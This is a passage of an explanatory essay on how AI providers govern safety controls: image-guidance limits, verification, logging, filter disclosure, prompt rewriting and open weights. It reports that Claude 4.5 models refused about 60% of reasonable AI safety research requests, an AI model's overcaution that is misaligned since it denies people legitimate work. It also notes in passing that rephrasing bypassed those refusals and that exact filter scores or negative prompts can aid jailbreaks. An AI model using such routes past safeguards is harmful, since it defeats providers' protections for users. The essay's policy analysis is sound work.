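Doubling the weights overwhelms the fixed subtraction but not the limit. The user still controls the rest of the image, which the second number represents. Concept Removal Guidance is similar, but it corrects the prompt's prediction before the guidance scale multiplies it. The argument for a final limit rests on arithmetic, and a provider would have to test the limit against hostile prompts. The limit would also miss unsafe content that the provider's description doesn't capture, and could distort harmless images that resemble unsafe ones.

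Verification lets a provider keep a risky capability available to people with a good reason to use it. Anthropic applies this to whole models. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2, but only organisations that pass a verification programme can use it. A provider could also require verification before letting users choose any steering vector or set a very loose safety threshold. However, independent artists and students are less likely than companies to have an account team or to pass such a programme. Verification also identifies only the customer, so it doesn't show who is using the key. Anthropic's option to refuse requests from unlisted network addresses limits the damage if a key leaks.

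Logging lets providers act on misuse that gets past their controls. Since October 2026, companies that resell access to Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for, so Anthropic can restrict one customer instead of the whole company. When users can change a setting, the log should record its value as well as the prompt. If blocked images clustered at the maximum guidance scale, the provider would know to lower the limit. But logs help only after misuse has happened, and they reduce users' privacy somewhat. For example, Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 unless it expressly authorises an exception. Someone working with medical or legal records may find that hard to accept.

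### Disclosing what the provider suppresses

If an output filter removes two of the four images a user requested from Imagen, the user can tell that something happened. Safety guidance alters an image without removing it, so the user may blame the model or their own prompt for the result. A provider that uses guidance therefore has more to disclose than one that only blocks images.

Google's Imagen can return a code that identifies the reason for a block, such as violence or the likeness of a celebrity, and whether the prompt or the image caused it. It can also return scores for categories such as weapons and drugs, rounded to one decimal place. Google withholds the scores for some sensitive filters, which is defensible because an attacker could use exact scores to adjust a prompt until it just passes. Naming the category helps an honest user while giving an attacker little measurable feedback.

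Providers also change prompts. Imagen's prompt rewriter is on by default and adds detail to the user's prompt. Google returns the rewritten version only if the original has fewer than 30 words, so someone who writes a longer prompt can't see what the model received unless they turn the rewriter off. FLUX.2 [pro] also expands prompts by default and lets developers disable this. Rewriting could serve as a safety measure, though neither company describes it as one. A provider that used it that way should show users the rewritten prompt.

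Settings can also force researchers to make awkward trade-offs. Imagen lets developers fix the random seed, which makes an image reproducible, only if they turn off the digital watermark. Researchers who want others to check an experiment therefore have to produce images that are harder to identify as AI-generated.

The case for letting users set controls is strongest where the provider's judgement is crude. An artist painting a battlefield or a nude figure may lose legitimate work to a setting chosen for children. Researchers have the same problem with text. Anthropic found that its Claude 4.5 models refused about 60% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research because the requests used language common in jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 14%. Rephrasing often got around the refusals, so they may have obstructed honest users more than determined attackers. The fall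 to 14% shows that better training can remove part of the need for a user control, which supports Anthropic's stated reason for ending prefill, although it doesn't help researchers whose requests the model still refuses.

People who argue for tighter control point out that restrictions and misuse affect different people. An artist who loses a slider can usually find another tool, while the victim of a fake nude or a scam never agreed to take part. A hosted service also gives every user the same settings at once, so one person who finds a dangerous combination can share it with thousands.

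Much of this disagreement depends on whether the provider can recognise harm in the finished output. Classifiers can detect nudity in images fairly well, so a provider with a good one can give artists considerable freedom and still block the images it has to. It is much harder to tell whether a polite email is part of a scam, so controls that weaken a language model's refusals should have tighter limits. Hidden suppression is a separate complaint, which a provider can address by publishing the categories it suppresses, without letting users change any more settings.

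A provider can also bear some of the cost of false refusals. Google doesn't charge for images that its filters block. Anthropic doesn't charge for refusals that arrive before any output, except in three categories where it has measured few false positives. Both policies give the provider a small financial reason to keep false refusals low, but users still don't get the answer or image they wanted.

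### When the weights are public

Someone who has downloaded the model can bypass all of these restrictions. Black Forest Labs offers a small version of FLUX.2, called klein 4B, with open weights that run on consumer graphics cards. Users can change the guidance software, add a negative prompt or remove a safety check, and the company can't prevent or detect these changes. It can lower the maximum safety tolerance on its hosted models at any time, but it can't withdraw copies of klein 4B that people have already downloaded.

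The first of the five questions then has only one answer, since anyone can access every control. The developer has to make its decisions before release. It can filter the training data, which limits what reversed guidance can produce, or keep a more capable model on its own servers. It should also leave out of the release anything protected only by secrecy, such as a learned embedding of harmful content or a negative prompt that works as a jailbreak.

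Defaults still matter, because most people who use an open model aren't trying to make it unsafe. A safety checker that is on by default protects a small company that installs the model without reading all the documentation. Clear warnings about settings that weaken safeguards help for the same reason, though neither measure stops a deliberate attacker.

Any company that hosts an open model becomes its provider and must answer all five questions itself. The same model can therefore run with a fixed filter on one site and a filter that users can turn off on another. As with steering interfaces, the availability of alternatives makes a host's restrictions pointless mainly against skilled attackers, and the host is still responsible for what its own service produces.

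Open weights also reduce what artists and researchers lose when a hosted service closes a control to users. A researcher can study logit bias or arbitrary steering vectors on an open model, and an artist can make images with settings that no company has approved, though the open model may be weaker. Closing a control is therefore easier to justify when a comparable open model exists than when the hosted model can do something that no open model can.
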